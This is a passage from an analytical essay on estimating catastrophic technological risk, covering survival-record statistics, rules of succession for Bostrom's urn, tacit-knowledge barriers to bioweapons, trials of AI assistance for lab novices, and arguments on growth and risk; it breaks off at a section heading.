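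Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, although they call the evidence speculative. They cite President Kennedy's remark that the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 alone would have been more than four times their looser yearly bound. The odds of war and the chance of extinction are both guesses, but even if they are right, the crisis added less than one part in a thousand to the total hazard, which is far too little to detect from the survival record.

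The bounds can also be useful when modern conditions make an old hazard worse, as air travel could by helping a natural disease to spread. Anyone who claims that such a disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must believe that modern conditions have made it between 14 and 870 times as dangerous, depending on which bound they use. An epidemiologist could examine whether an increase that large is plausible.

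All these figures concern extinction. Humanity could have lost 15 percent of its population many times in prehistory and still survived, so its survival places no comparable limit on the risk of the devastation Bostrom has in mind.

### Splitting the hazard rate by domain

It is clearer to give each risk domain its own hazard rate, and to start counting exposure only when the domain opens. Let *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> and so on be the rates in different domains, and let *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on be the years for which each has been open. If each rate has been constant since its domain opened, the chance of having survived them all is

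*e*<sup>−*h*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub></sup> × *e*<sup>−*h*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub></sup> × …

For asteroid impacts, *x* is at least 200,000 years, and for nuclear war it is about 81. For a closed domain, *x* is zero, so its term equals 1 no matter how dangerous the domain turns out to be. So in 1938, people could not have used the record to settle a disagreement about nuclear weapons.

An example shows how much this matters. Take someone whose prior belief about a domain, meaning their belief before seeing any record, is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 in 1,000 a year. They think very low rates are the most plausible, but they leave some room for rates several times higher than the mean. After *x* years without a catastrophe, their chance of at least one in the next *t* years works out as

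*t* / (1,000 + *x* + *t*)

The prior has the same effect as an extra thousand years of safe experience. With 200,000 years of real exposure, the chance of catastrophe in the next century is about 0.05 percent. With 81 years it is 8.5 percent, and for a domain that opens today it is 9.1 percent. Changing the prior mean shows which of these results depend on it:

| Expected rate before seeing any record | Chance in the next century after 200,000 years of exposure | After 81 years | With no exposure |
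|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 a year | 0.05% | 36% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 0.05% | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.05% | 0.98% | 0.99% |

People who started out disagreeing by a factor of a hundred would agree almost perfectly about an old natural hazard but still disagree nearly as much as before about a new domain. The 81 years since 1945 reduce the pessimist's estimate from 50 to 36 percent, but they barely change the estimate of anyone who began with a lower expected rate.

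The last column assumes that the domain opens now. If it had an even chance of opening halfway through the century, and otherwise stayed closed, the 9.1 percent would fall to about 2.4 percent. A forecast for an undiscovered danger therefore needs estimates of whether and when someone will discover it, and of how dangerous it would be.

Letting the overall rate change smoothly with time doesn't solve this problem. *Contact Inequality* (2020), which models how long technological civilizations last, starts with a constant hazard like that of a decaying atomic nucleus. It also considers the Weibull distribution, a more flexible curve in which the hazard can rise or fall with age, and fits both curves to the lifespans of fossil families. A Weibull curve could describe species that become hardier with age, but someone who fitted one to human history up to 1938 would have had no reason to add a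 jump in 1945.

### Past discoveries as a record

Splitting the hazard rate this way can make each new domain look more isolated than it is. Gunpowder, synthetic chemistry, fission and a great many other discoveries were each once new, with no safety record, and none has devastated civilization so far. If discoveries were usually lethal, we would expect one to have done so by now, so past discoveries are evidence about the next one even though nobody has been exposed to it yet. This is the best argument available to people who find survival reassuring, and it uses the same model Bostrom uses to argue for caution, in which discoveries are balls drawn from an urn.

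Engler and Fischer (2024), in *Drawing blanks and winning*, see a need to assess the catastrophic risk that comes with human ingenuity if Bostrom's urn does contain a black ball. The simplest tool for the job is Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose that someone has drawn *n* balls, none of them black, and initially thought every possible share of black balls equally likely. The rule gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next ball is black. For at least one black ball in the next *m* draws, the chance is

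*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Laplace illustrated the rule with the sunrise. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recounts, he took the earth to be 5,000 years old, which gave 1,826,213 sunrises and a chance of 1 in 1,826,215 that the sun would fail to rise the next day. Readers have mocked that figure ever since, although Laplace recognized that the rule does not suit cases where people have other reasons to expect a regularity, such as some knowledge of astronomy.

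RobertHarling (2020), in *A toy model for technological existential risk*, a post on a discussion forum, applied the rule to the urn. He took a black ball to mean human extinction, a narrower definition than Bostrom's. Since nobody can count inventions precisely, he tried several substitutes. Recomputing his figures gives the following:

| What counts as a draw | Draws so far | Draws in the next century | Chance of a black ball |
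|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| A year since industrialization | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
| A billion dollars of world output since 1750 | 3.94 million | 37.6 million | 90% |

All four rows describe the same unbroken record of survival. Their results differ because each is close to *m*/(*n* + *m*), the share of all draws up to the end of the next century that are still to come. A century is short compared with the time since farming began, but if the economy grows by 2 percent a year, as RobertHarling assumes, people will produce about ten times as much in the next century as they have since 1750.

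He suspected, but had not proved, that the size of each draw hardly mattered. This follows from the formula when the numbers are large. Counting output in millions of dollars would multiply both *n* and *m* by a thousand and leave the result practically unchanged. Replacing years with output makes a large difference because output per year has grown.

None of these units is a good measure of discovery. Counting years since farming began gives 5000 BC as much weight as 1945, although RobertHarling thinks most technology came in the last 250 years. Output gives recent years too much weight, because it includes things like haircuts that produce no discoveries. If discoveries become harder to make as research advances, they will also increase more slowly than output. The 90 percent figure is therefore no better founded than the 1 percent figure. Still, a record of past discoveries is less reassuring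 if people are about to make many more of them.

People who consider particular dangers give much lower estimates than most of these figures. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, who had excellent records on earlier questions, put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 percent. Experts on the various risks put it at 6 percent. These forecasts may be wrong, but the forecasters could use what they knew about weapons, diseases and defenses, which Laplace's rule leaves out.

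The rule has another problem when a record is short, because its answer depends on how the record is divided into trials. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and calculates a one-in-three chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 10/21, or about 48 percent. To remove this dependence, Sevilla and Erdil propose *t*/(*T* + *t*) as the chance of an event in the next *t* years, after *T* years without one.

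Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a 55 percent chance of nuclear war in the next century, based on 81 years of exposure, and almost 100 percent for a catastrophe in a domain that opened yesterday. Neither figure is much evidence of the actual danger. They warn that the formula does badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait before the event. A new domain has almost no record, so its risk has to be estimated another way.

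Another problem is that Laplace's rule treats inventions as interchangeable. It assumes that the order of the draws doesn't matter, so the wheel is as informative about the next discovery as fission is. RobertHarling worries that the black balls may lie deeper in the urn because technology becomes more powerful over time. If so, we should have expected a long run of early white balls, and that run is weak evidence about what comes next.

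The error could also run the other way. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that independent draws leave no room for the protective inventions Nielsen had in mind. We could respond by counting only discoveries that resemble the ones we fear, but there are very few of those, and we don't yet know how some of them will turn out. Nuclear weapons have not devastated civilization in 81 years, but thousands of them still exist, so it's too early to count them as a draw that turned out well.

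### If there may be no black ball at all

Laplace's rule implies that, however many white balls someone has drawn, an endless series of draws is certain to produce a black one eventually, which many people find absurd. This is because the rule starts by giving zero probability to an urn without black balls, and no evidence can raise a probability from zero. In a comment on RobertHarling's post, NunoSempere said he would assign some chance to there being no black balls, and that this would eventually bring his estimate of the risk close to zero.

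In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane had proposed a rule that does this. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, correct an error in his formula and set out its consequences. Applied to the urn, the rule begins with a 50 percent chance that there are no black balls. The other 50 percent covers urns that have some, with every share of black balls equally likely. After *n* white balls, the chance that there are no black balls rises to (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance of drawing one in the next *m* draws becomes

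1/(*n* + 2) × *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After 250 yearly draws without a black ball, the probability of drawing one in the next 100 is about 0.1 percent, compared with 28 percent under Laplace's rule. The whole reduction comes from treating the existence of a black ball as an open question.

It is also unreliable, because it depends heavily on how finely we divide the draws. Here is the same period since industrialization, with the same century ahead, in three different units:

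| Length of one draw | Laplace's rule | With a 50% prior that no black ball exists |
|---|---|---|
| A decade | 28% | 1% |
| A year | 28% | 0.1% |
| A day | 29% | 0.0003% |

The history is the same in every row. The last column changes because the rule assumes that, in an urn with black balls, every share of black balls is equally likely, which makes half the balls black on average. If each day counts as one draw, this means expecting a civilization-ending invention every other day. Two and a half centuries of survival thoroughly refute that expectation, but hardly anyone held it.

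A more realistic alternative is that black balls are rare if they exist. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a version of the formula that allows for this. If urns with black balls contain on average about one per thousand balls, and the prior probability that there are none is still 50 percent, drawing 250 white balls raises that probability only to 56 percent. The chance of drawing at least one black ball in the next hundred draws is then about 3.3 percent.

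This is about thirty times the earlier figure, even though we assumed that black balls are much rarer. We would already have drawn a black ball from an urn full of them, but an urn with one in a thousand could easily produce 250 white balls in a row. The 0.1 percent estimate is falsely reassuring because it compares an urn with no black balls to urns that nobody had reason to believe in.

It's also unclear why anyone should give 50 percent to an urn with no black balls. Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrate the rule with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Some feature of numbers could make the conjecture true in every case, so it is sensible to take it seriously. Nobody has suggested a comparable law that would make every possible invention survivable. Someone might still reach 50 percent by judging that destruction on that scale is too difficult,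 but that would be a judgment about technology and would have little to do with the white balls drawn so far.

NunoSempere also raised selection effects, since nobody would be left to record a ball that caused extinction. If Thomas is right, survival counts as ordinary evidence even for such a ball. As RobertHarling replied, the worry is weaker still for Bostrom's black balls, because most people would survive a catastrophe that only just met Bostrom's definition, and they would remember it.

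### Years or discoveries as the unit

A constant-risk model whose periods are years gives every year the same hazard rate, so it can't represent a discovery that changes the risk. Fitting the model to a longer record doesn't fix this, because it only improves the estimate of that one rate.

The exclusion disappears if we hold the chance per discovery constant instead. Suppose one discovery in 100,000 is a black ball. If people make ten discoveries a year, the yearly risk is 0.01 percent, and if they make a hundred, it is 0.1 percent, although the urn is the same. RobertHarling's calculation with economic output works this way, which is why it could give such a high figure after a history without disasters.

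Assuming a constant risk per discovery rules out discoveries that make later ones safer, as well as a trend toward more dangerous ones. It also places all the danger at the moment of discovery, which is wrong for nuclear weapons. Their invention did not destroy civilization in 1945, but it created a risk that has continued ever since.

One model can include both features. Suppose that researchers open a new domain every twenty years, and that each domain adds a catastrophic risk of 1 in 10,000 a year for as long as it stays open. The chance of catastrophe is about 2 percent over the first hundred years and nearly 7 percent over the second, because new domains add to the risk from the old ones. The yearly risk keeps rising even though each new domain is no more dangerous than the last and they open at a steady pace. People at the end of the first century would almost certainly have seen no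 catastrophe, just as they would in a world without these risks.

The numbers in this model are invented, and two of its assumptions make its results more pessimistic. The first is that nobody ever makes an open domain safer. The second is that domains will keep opening on schedule, although practical obstacles kept nuclear war impossible for years after physicists understood fission.

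## The case that practical barriers outlast discovery

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefense at George Mason University, argues that the main barrier to making biological weapons is expertise, and that it has held back even rich states for decades. Many officials and analysts have instead concluded that these weapons must be easy to make once the science is public. Biological weapons have no equivalent of the main practical obstacle to the first atomic bombs, which was obtaining uranium-235 and plutonium. Microorganisms occur in nature, and universities and drug companies buy the same equipment that a weapons program would need.

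### What a published result leaves out

A scientific paper usually leaves out part of the method it describes. Zimmer (2026), in The New York Times, reports that when Renee Wegrzyn was a postdoctoral researcher working on proteins, her laboratory notebook captured only a fraction of what she did, and she had to cut that down further for publication. Researchers who try to repeat a published experiment fail surprisingly often, sometimes because the original result was wrong and sometimes because they lack a skill that the first team never wrote down.

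Skill of this kind is tacit knowledge, an idea that goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of biologists who remark that their cells look happy. An experienced worker can see this at a glance but would struggle to tell a beginner what to look for. People often don't know they have such skills, so they can't write them down. Living material also reacts to humidity, water acidity and handling, so a procedure that works in one laboratory may need adjusting in the next.

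Her book adds that large projects depend on knowledge divided among specialists in different fields, who learn to fit their parts together by working side by side. Someone who steals the documents or recruits one of the experts therefore gets only a fraction of the method. Experience with one organism is also of limited use with another, so a program that switches organisms after a failure has to repeat much of the learning.

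If she is right, methods of this kind can be lost. Nobody could make physicists forget fission after 1939, but tacit knowledge decays when people stop practicing it, and a team's shared knowledge is lost when the team breaks up. She found this happening even in the American nuclear weapons laboratories as their experienced designers left. A field that depends on such knowledge could become harder to enter over time, even though the underlying science remains available in libraries.

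### Two state programs

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best evidence comes from interviews with people who worked in the American and Soviet biological weapons programs. In the 1970s the Soviet Union staffed a new institute called Vector with some of the country's leading virologists. She tells Hear This Idea that they needed about five years to learn weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists from another institute were training them. The Americans started from scratch with scientists from top universities, and her interviewees thought it had taken them about two decades. According to research on nuclear weapons that she also cites, a civilian physicist needs five to ten years to become a weapons physicist.

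The Soviet program lasted some sixty years and cost an estimated 35 billion dollars. It turned several well-known disease agents into weapons. But its main goal in the last two decades was to engineer new agents, and according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that work never got beyond an exploratory stage. Iraq's program ran for twenty years and employed about a hundred people. It spent more than 80 million dollars in its last five years but produced weapons that hardly worked.

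She blames much of this on organization. Tacit knowledge passes between people who work close together, move between teams and talk informally. A secret program has to discourage all of that. The Soviet authorities limited contact between units so that no one would know too much, and the staff who had to turn laboratory results into large-scale production ran into repeated trouble. In both countries leaders set goals that the scientists could not meet, promoted people for loyalty and demanded results before the necessary groundwork was complete. They also punished failure severely, which led some staff to fake their data. (The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had similar problems on a smaller scale.)

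Secrecy therefore hinders larger projects more, and outsiders can add to the difficulty. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley favors international inspections for this reason. A team that keeps having to hide, move or stop its work will lose some of the knowledge it has built up, even if inspectors never catch it.

These histories are strong evidence that money, equipment and published science are not enough. They are weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the Soviet and Iraqi governments wanted military weapons, which have to be storable, predictable and usable on command. A program can miss that standard and still be very dangerous. The Soviet program reportedly built up large stockpiles, and its accidents killed people. The difficulty of the biology is also hard to separate from the effects of bad management. If leaders in both countries wrecked their own programs, a better-run state might have got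 much further with the same science.

One of her findings about scientists' opinions also calls for some caution. Former weapons scientists often told her at first that a terrorist group could easily make such a weapon. When she asked them to go through the process stage by stage, they kept naming more things the group would have to know, and eventually admitted that it was not so simple. Their second answer was probably better informed, but listing everything that could go wrong makes almost any task look harder, including many that people complete successfully.

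### Do experts doubt the worst case?

Some writers reject high estimates of extreme biological risk because of these practical obstacles. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that by 2100 an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. The philosopher Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, reviews Ord's evidence for the figure, including laboratory accidents, state weapons programs and the spread of biotechnology to amateurs. He observes that skeptics accept nearly all of these facts and that Ord never explains how to get from them to 1 in 30.

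Thorstad adds that specialists who have examined these dangers describe them as much smaller. In 2014 the US government commissioned a thousand-page assessment of research that gives pathogens new abilities, and it modeled no outcome worse than 80 million deaths. Catherine Jefferson and colleagues concluded that a bioterrorist attack would most likely be crude and would kill far fewer people than in popular scenarios. An expert on the Soviet program judged that it never produced a weapon that could change the outcome of a battle.

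Eighty million deaths would be about 1 percent of the people alive today. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is 15 percent, or about 1.2 billion deaths. So someone can agree with Thorstad that an existential catastrophe is very unlikely and still think a laboratory accident could be among the worst disasters in history.

Thorstad also claims that *most* experts are deeply skeptical of Ord's estimate, but his evidence comes from too few people to establish that. Readers who checked an earlier part of his series found two papers with seven authors between them, and a four-person panel that one of those authors had convened. Forecasting tournaments can't settle this either, partly because the best-known one recruited heavily from the effective altruism movement, where concern about such risks is common. Franz and Alexanian interviewed more than a dozen biosecurity experts for the careers organization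 80,000 Hours. They describe a field with a lot of disagreement, and had to offer anonymity so that people would speak candidly.

Thorstad seems right that Ord's figure lacks a derivation. But a poorly supported estimate can still be roughly correct, and his criticism gives no reason to prefer any particular lower number. One reader also objected beneath the post that Ord's estimate covers the period to 2100, and that what a weapons program could do in 1985 tells us little about what people could do with the science of 2085. Another replied that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, so the overall trend is hard to predict.

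### When tools carry the skill

The objection about future technology is also the main objection to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument. If machines, commercial services and software can supply the missing skill, people could overcome the barrier she describes without an apprenticeship. She expected this objection and rejected it, on the grounds that a machine embodies only part of what its designers knew and rarely automates every step, so someone still has to notice when it goes wrong and work out why. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues much the same about artificial intelligence, saying that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship, which no amount of reading can replace.

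Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term "tacit knowledge" groups together skills of very different difficulty. Writing for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, they sort these skills by learning time. A beginner can learn routine manual techniques in days with a supervisor, or in weeks without one. Learning to reliably follow a longer procedure takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years, and they accept that this is a real barrier for novices.

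They then argue that the simplest route to serious harm requires only basic skills. Many people already have these skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering organisms. It is much harder for an outsider to check whether basic skills are enough to cause a catastrophe than to document how common they are, because detailed evidence that they are enough would be dangerous to publish.

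Their argument has an awkward consequence under Sotos's formula. If basic skill were enough, the number of people who hold the method, *E*, would already be very large. Suppose that a million people have held it for ten years, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it successfully. We should then expect about ten attacks, with only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of seeing none. But as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, nobody has yet carried out biological warfare on the scale of millions of deaths. So either the method takes much more than basic skill, or far fewer than one holder in a million would use it in a given year. We can't tell which from the record. If rare motives protect us, giving the skill to ten times as many people would make the danger about ten times greater.

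Software has begun to take over some of the intermediate work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents, which are programs that carry out several steps toward a goal without supervision, on tasks that combine biology with programming. Leading models already match or exceed human experts on these tasks. One model also wrote and ran the instructions for a standard DNA procedure on a laboratory robot, and the procedure worked. This is direct evidence that a person's hands are not always necessary, although it concerned a single procedure, and people had already bought and set up the robot.

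Companies now sell access to automated laboratories. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports that the American firm Ginkgo Bioworks has opened one where customers describe an experiment in plain language, receive a price and leave the work to machines. These customers need much less manual skill, but the company sees each order and can refuse it, just as many firms that make DNA to order already screen requests. The barrier then depends less on the customer's skill and more on how carefully companies check orders and whether the law requires them to.

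In a survey of 300 industry leaders that R&D World also reports, only 1 percent thought AI was delivering value in the "wet" laboratory, where people handle physical samples, compared with 54 percent for regulatory paperwork. This suggests that laboratory automation is still at an early stage. The survey is weaker evidence about novices, because drug companies already employ skilled technicians and gain little from software that imitates them.

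### A trial with 153 novices

For several years people argued, with very little direct evidence, about whether AI could replace laboratory experience. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the early studies, described many of them as speculative or poorly documented and found that the available literature did not suggest an immediate risk from the models of that time. Most studies tested written plans, and the few that put people in a laboratory were mostly very small or very short.

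Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger test in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. They received goals but no procedures and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

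The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed a core sequence of three tasks, which was the main measure. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 percent and 12 percent. They overestimated both groups, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that even knowledgeable people underestimate practical difficulty.

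Nine finishers are too few to show that AI made no difference. If AI had no effect, the chance that exactly four of the nine would come from the AI group was about 24 percent. The chance was about 18 percent if AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4, about 10 percent if it doubled the rate, and about 4 percent if it tripled the rate. A tripling therefore fits less well, but the result favors no effect over a doubling by only about two and a half to one, and it barely distinguishes no effect from a multiplier of 1.4.

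Hong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

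The researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. The best estimate was that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a moderate loss, no effect and more than a doubling. The estimated chance of some benefit was about 86 percent. This is suggestive, but the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, and it depends on assumptions about how similar the tasks are.

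Other results point weakly in the same direction. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. This difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but passed it when the researchers counted only people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner.

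Keeping cells alive takes sterile technique and a trained eye, which people usually learn from a mentor, yet 55 percent of the novices in the internet group managed it with no mentor and no AI. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Video can evidently convey some of the tacit knowledge that written instructions leave out, so Jia and colleagues have a point about the easier skills. But nearly everyone failed to complete the core sequence.

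The trial was easier than a real project in several ways. The participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials or hide what they were doing, and they completed each task separately rather than as part of one continuous process. The trial also involved none of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's organizational barriers. But its results may understate what AI can do, because the participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and the models have since improved.

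### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) searched the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the reason the novices failed. Better models might not help them much if they lacked manual skill, but the next generation of software could remove the barrier if the problem was wrong answers from the models.

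They concentrated on a task that began with choosing the correct pieces of DNA from a supplied set, a decision that requires only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12, or 21 percent, went on to succeed. Some of the failures that looked like poor lab work were wrong choices of DNA, because many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 33 people used the right pieces in their last attempt, and four of those used the wrong method to join them. That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 percent.

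The 41 percent figure is probably generous, since people who made the right choices may also have been more careful workers. Even so, the reanalysis shows that a good part of the failure happened before manual skill mattered. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often quickly produced plausible but wrong answers. Rodriguez and colleagues find that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. But 17 of the 29 people who had everything right on paper still failed in the lab, so correct advice would not have been enough for most of them.

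No research group appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The gains are much larger on purely digital work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of computer-based tasks.

Novices with AI help can score much lower on tests of laboratory troubleshooting than AI models working alone. On 322 difficult questions that SecureBio compiled, according to Hindustan Times, leading human experts averaged 22 percent on the portions they took, novices with AI help scored 28 percent, and recent models alone scored between 55 and 61 percent. The novices may have used weaker models, but part of the gap probably arose because they didn't know what to ask or which answers to trust. A model's high score is therefore a poor guide to what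 an untrained person can do with it, and an even poorer guide to how well that person can carry out the physical laboratory work.

Developers responded to such results cautiously. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. These are the companies' assessments of their own products, and "cannot rule out" is a deliberately low bar. A company can meet it because reassuring evidence is missing, even if no novice has been shown to succeed. The statements are good evidence that the companies take the possibility seriously, but they do little to show that the practical barrier has fallen.

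### Signs that a barrier has fallen

A convincing test of the skill barrier would have untrained people carry out a whole process, using a harmless substitute, in a laboratory they had set up themselves. If they succeeded nearly as often as trained staff at several sites, it would be hard to argue that the need for tacit knowledge still protects anyone. A smaller change would show up earlier among people with some training, because they are closer to success than novices and the same help could enable more of them to succeed. The 2025 trial tested hardly anyone like them.

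The trial's estimate of 1.42 is a ratio, so it doesn't show how many people can now cause a catastrophe. An increase of that size would add many hundreds of people if thousands of novices were already capable, but hardly any if almost none were. Researchers would need to measure the absolute success rate on a realistic task. On most of the trial's later tasks, that rate was low in both groups.

If barriers that depend on teamwork were weakening, the change would be visible in ordinary industry. Vaccine makers and other biotechnology firms also struggle to turn laboratory results into reliable production, and they too rely on experienced staff. If new firms began to do this in months without hiring such people, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument would be much weaker, since the Soviet virologists needed years even with expert teachers. Another sign would be laboratories routinely repeating one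 another's experiments from the published paper alone, without calling or visiting the original team. That would mean scientists had found a way to write down what they have so far had to learn in person.

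## The case that knowledge removes more risk than it adds

If the practical barriers to a dangerous technology weaken, people will need other protection, much of which would have to come from research. The physicist David Deutsch argues more generally in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that all evils result from a lack of knowledge, so a society that tries to stay safe by learning less is making a mistake.

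### Problems nobody foresees

Deutsch starts from how dangerous the world is for people who know little. A winter night in Oxfordshire can kill within hours anyone who lacks clothing or shelter, and nearly all the species that ever lived are extinct. He expects new problems to keep arriving whatever people do. People can foresee and prevent some, but others will surprise them, and the outcome will then depend on how much they know, how rich they are and how fast they can learn. A society that had stopped doing research would face the next surprise with only the knowledge it already had.

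Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration* makes a similar point about wealth. Rich countries with advanced technology can deal with many problems as they come up, so they don't need perfect foresight, which nobody has.

The evidence on ordinary deaths strongly supports Deutsch's view. World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about four months a year for decades. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, attributes a little over half of that rise to science.

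It is harder to show that knowledge reduces the risk of extinction. The length of human survival suggests that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 87,000 chance of ending the species in any year. Even if research removed all of that risk, a single new danger of 1 in 10,000 a year would outweigh the gain. So the claim that knowledge makes extinction less likely depends mainly on whether later discoveries protect people from the dangers that earlier ones created.

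Deutsch thinks people can solve any problem that the laws of physics allow them to solve, but he doesn't promise that they will do it in time. For example, a vaccine could arrive after a pandemic has killed most people.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

Deutsch also argues, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that nobody can predict what people will know in the future. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that nobody can predict by scientific methods what science will discover, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, nobody can predict the course of history either, at least to the extent that it depends on new knowledge.

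Predicting in 1933 that neutrons would split uranium, for example, would have required the idea that Meitner and Frisch had at the end of 1938.

Deutsch uses the argument against pessimists such as the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave civilization only an even chance of surviving the century. Deutsch calls such forecasts prophecy, and he thinks they tend to be pessimistic because we can already see some of the problems but not their solutions.

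Popper's argument is a fair criticism of anyone who lists known dangers and assumes defenses will stay as they are. But we can't foresee undiscovered dangers either. A physicist who listed the world's dangers in 1933 would have left out nuclear war. Popper's argument also doesn't imply that unknown solutions outnumber unknown dangers or arrive before them, so it counts against confident reassurance as much as confident alarm.

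Deutsch is also optimistic because he thinks open societies correct their mistakes and so tend to learn faster than their enemies. That advantage helps when each side has to make its own discoveries, but much less when a small group can use what an open society has published, because the group needs only one method that works and the defenders have to be ready for all of them.

Popper's argument also has limits. He accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, and his argument doesn't rule out estimating how often discoveries of a given kind will occur. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones. Dangerous discoveries are hard to estimate this way because there are few past cases to count.

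### Time spent in danger

Some economists try to avoid guessing what people will discover by modeling only how the hazard rate changes as technology advances. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask whether speeding up technology as a whole makes an existential catastrophe more likely.

They distinguish two kinds of danger. *State risk* accrues for as long as a given level of technology lasts. The risk of nuclear war, for example, continues as long as the arsenals exist. *Transition risk* comes once, when people introduce a new technology. For example, physicists worried that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

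Suppose that all risk is state risk. Let *A* be the level of technology, *h*(*A*) the yearly hazard rate at that level and *s*(*A*) the speed at which technology is advancing when it gets there. The total hazard over the whole future is

*X* = ∫ *h*(*A*) / *s*(*A*) d*A*

and the chance that the catastrophe never happens is *e*<sup>−*X*</sup>. The speed is in the denominator because faster progress means less time at each level. If a dangerous stage lasts a century and carries a risk of 0.5 percent a year, people have about a 61 percent chance of getting through it. If they pass through the same stage in fifty years, the chance rises to about 78 percent. If they stop there and stay, they will eventually suffer the catastrophe.

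Speeding up helps only if the hazard rate eventually falls toward zero fast enough to keep *X* finite. If it doesn't, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that, with pure state risk, faster progress either improves the chance of lasting survival or leaves it unchanged. They add that returning to the technology of 1924 would probably lower the yearly risk, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again.

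The result is correct, but "sooner or later" can mean a very long time. A society that goes through a century at a risk of 1 percent a year and is perfectly safe afterwards has a 37 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. A society that stays forever at 0.01 percent a year has a 90 percent chance of surviving a thousand years, and its chance doesn't drop to 37 percent until 10,000 years have passed. A commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly suggested that the case for speed fails if the peak of risk is high enough. Someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries could reasonably choose to stay at the low, constant risk.

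Faster progress also makes catastrophe come sooner when nobody makes the new dangers safer. In the earlier example, researchers opened a new domain every twenty years, and the chance of catastrophe in the first century was about 2 percent. If they open one every ten years, the chance is more than 4 percent. Catastrophe eventually happens at either rate, but it will probably happen much earlier at the faster one.

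### Why richer societies buy more safety

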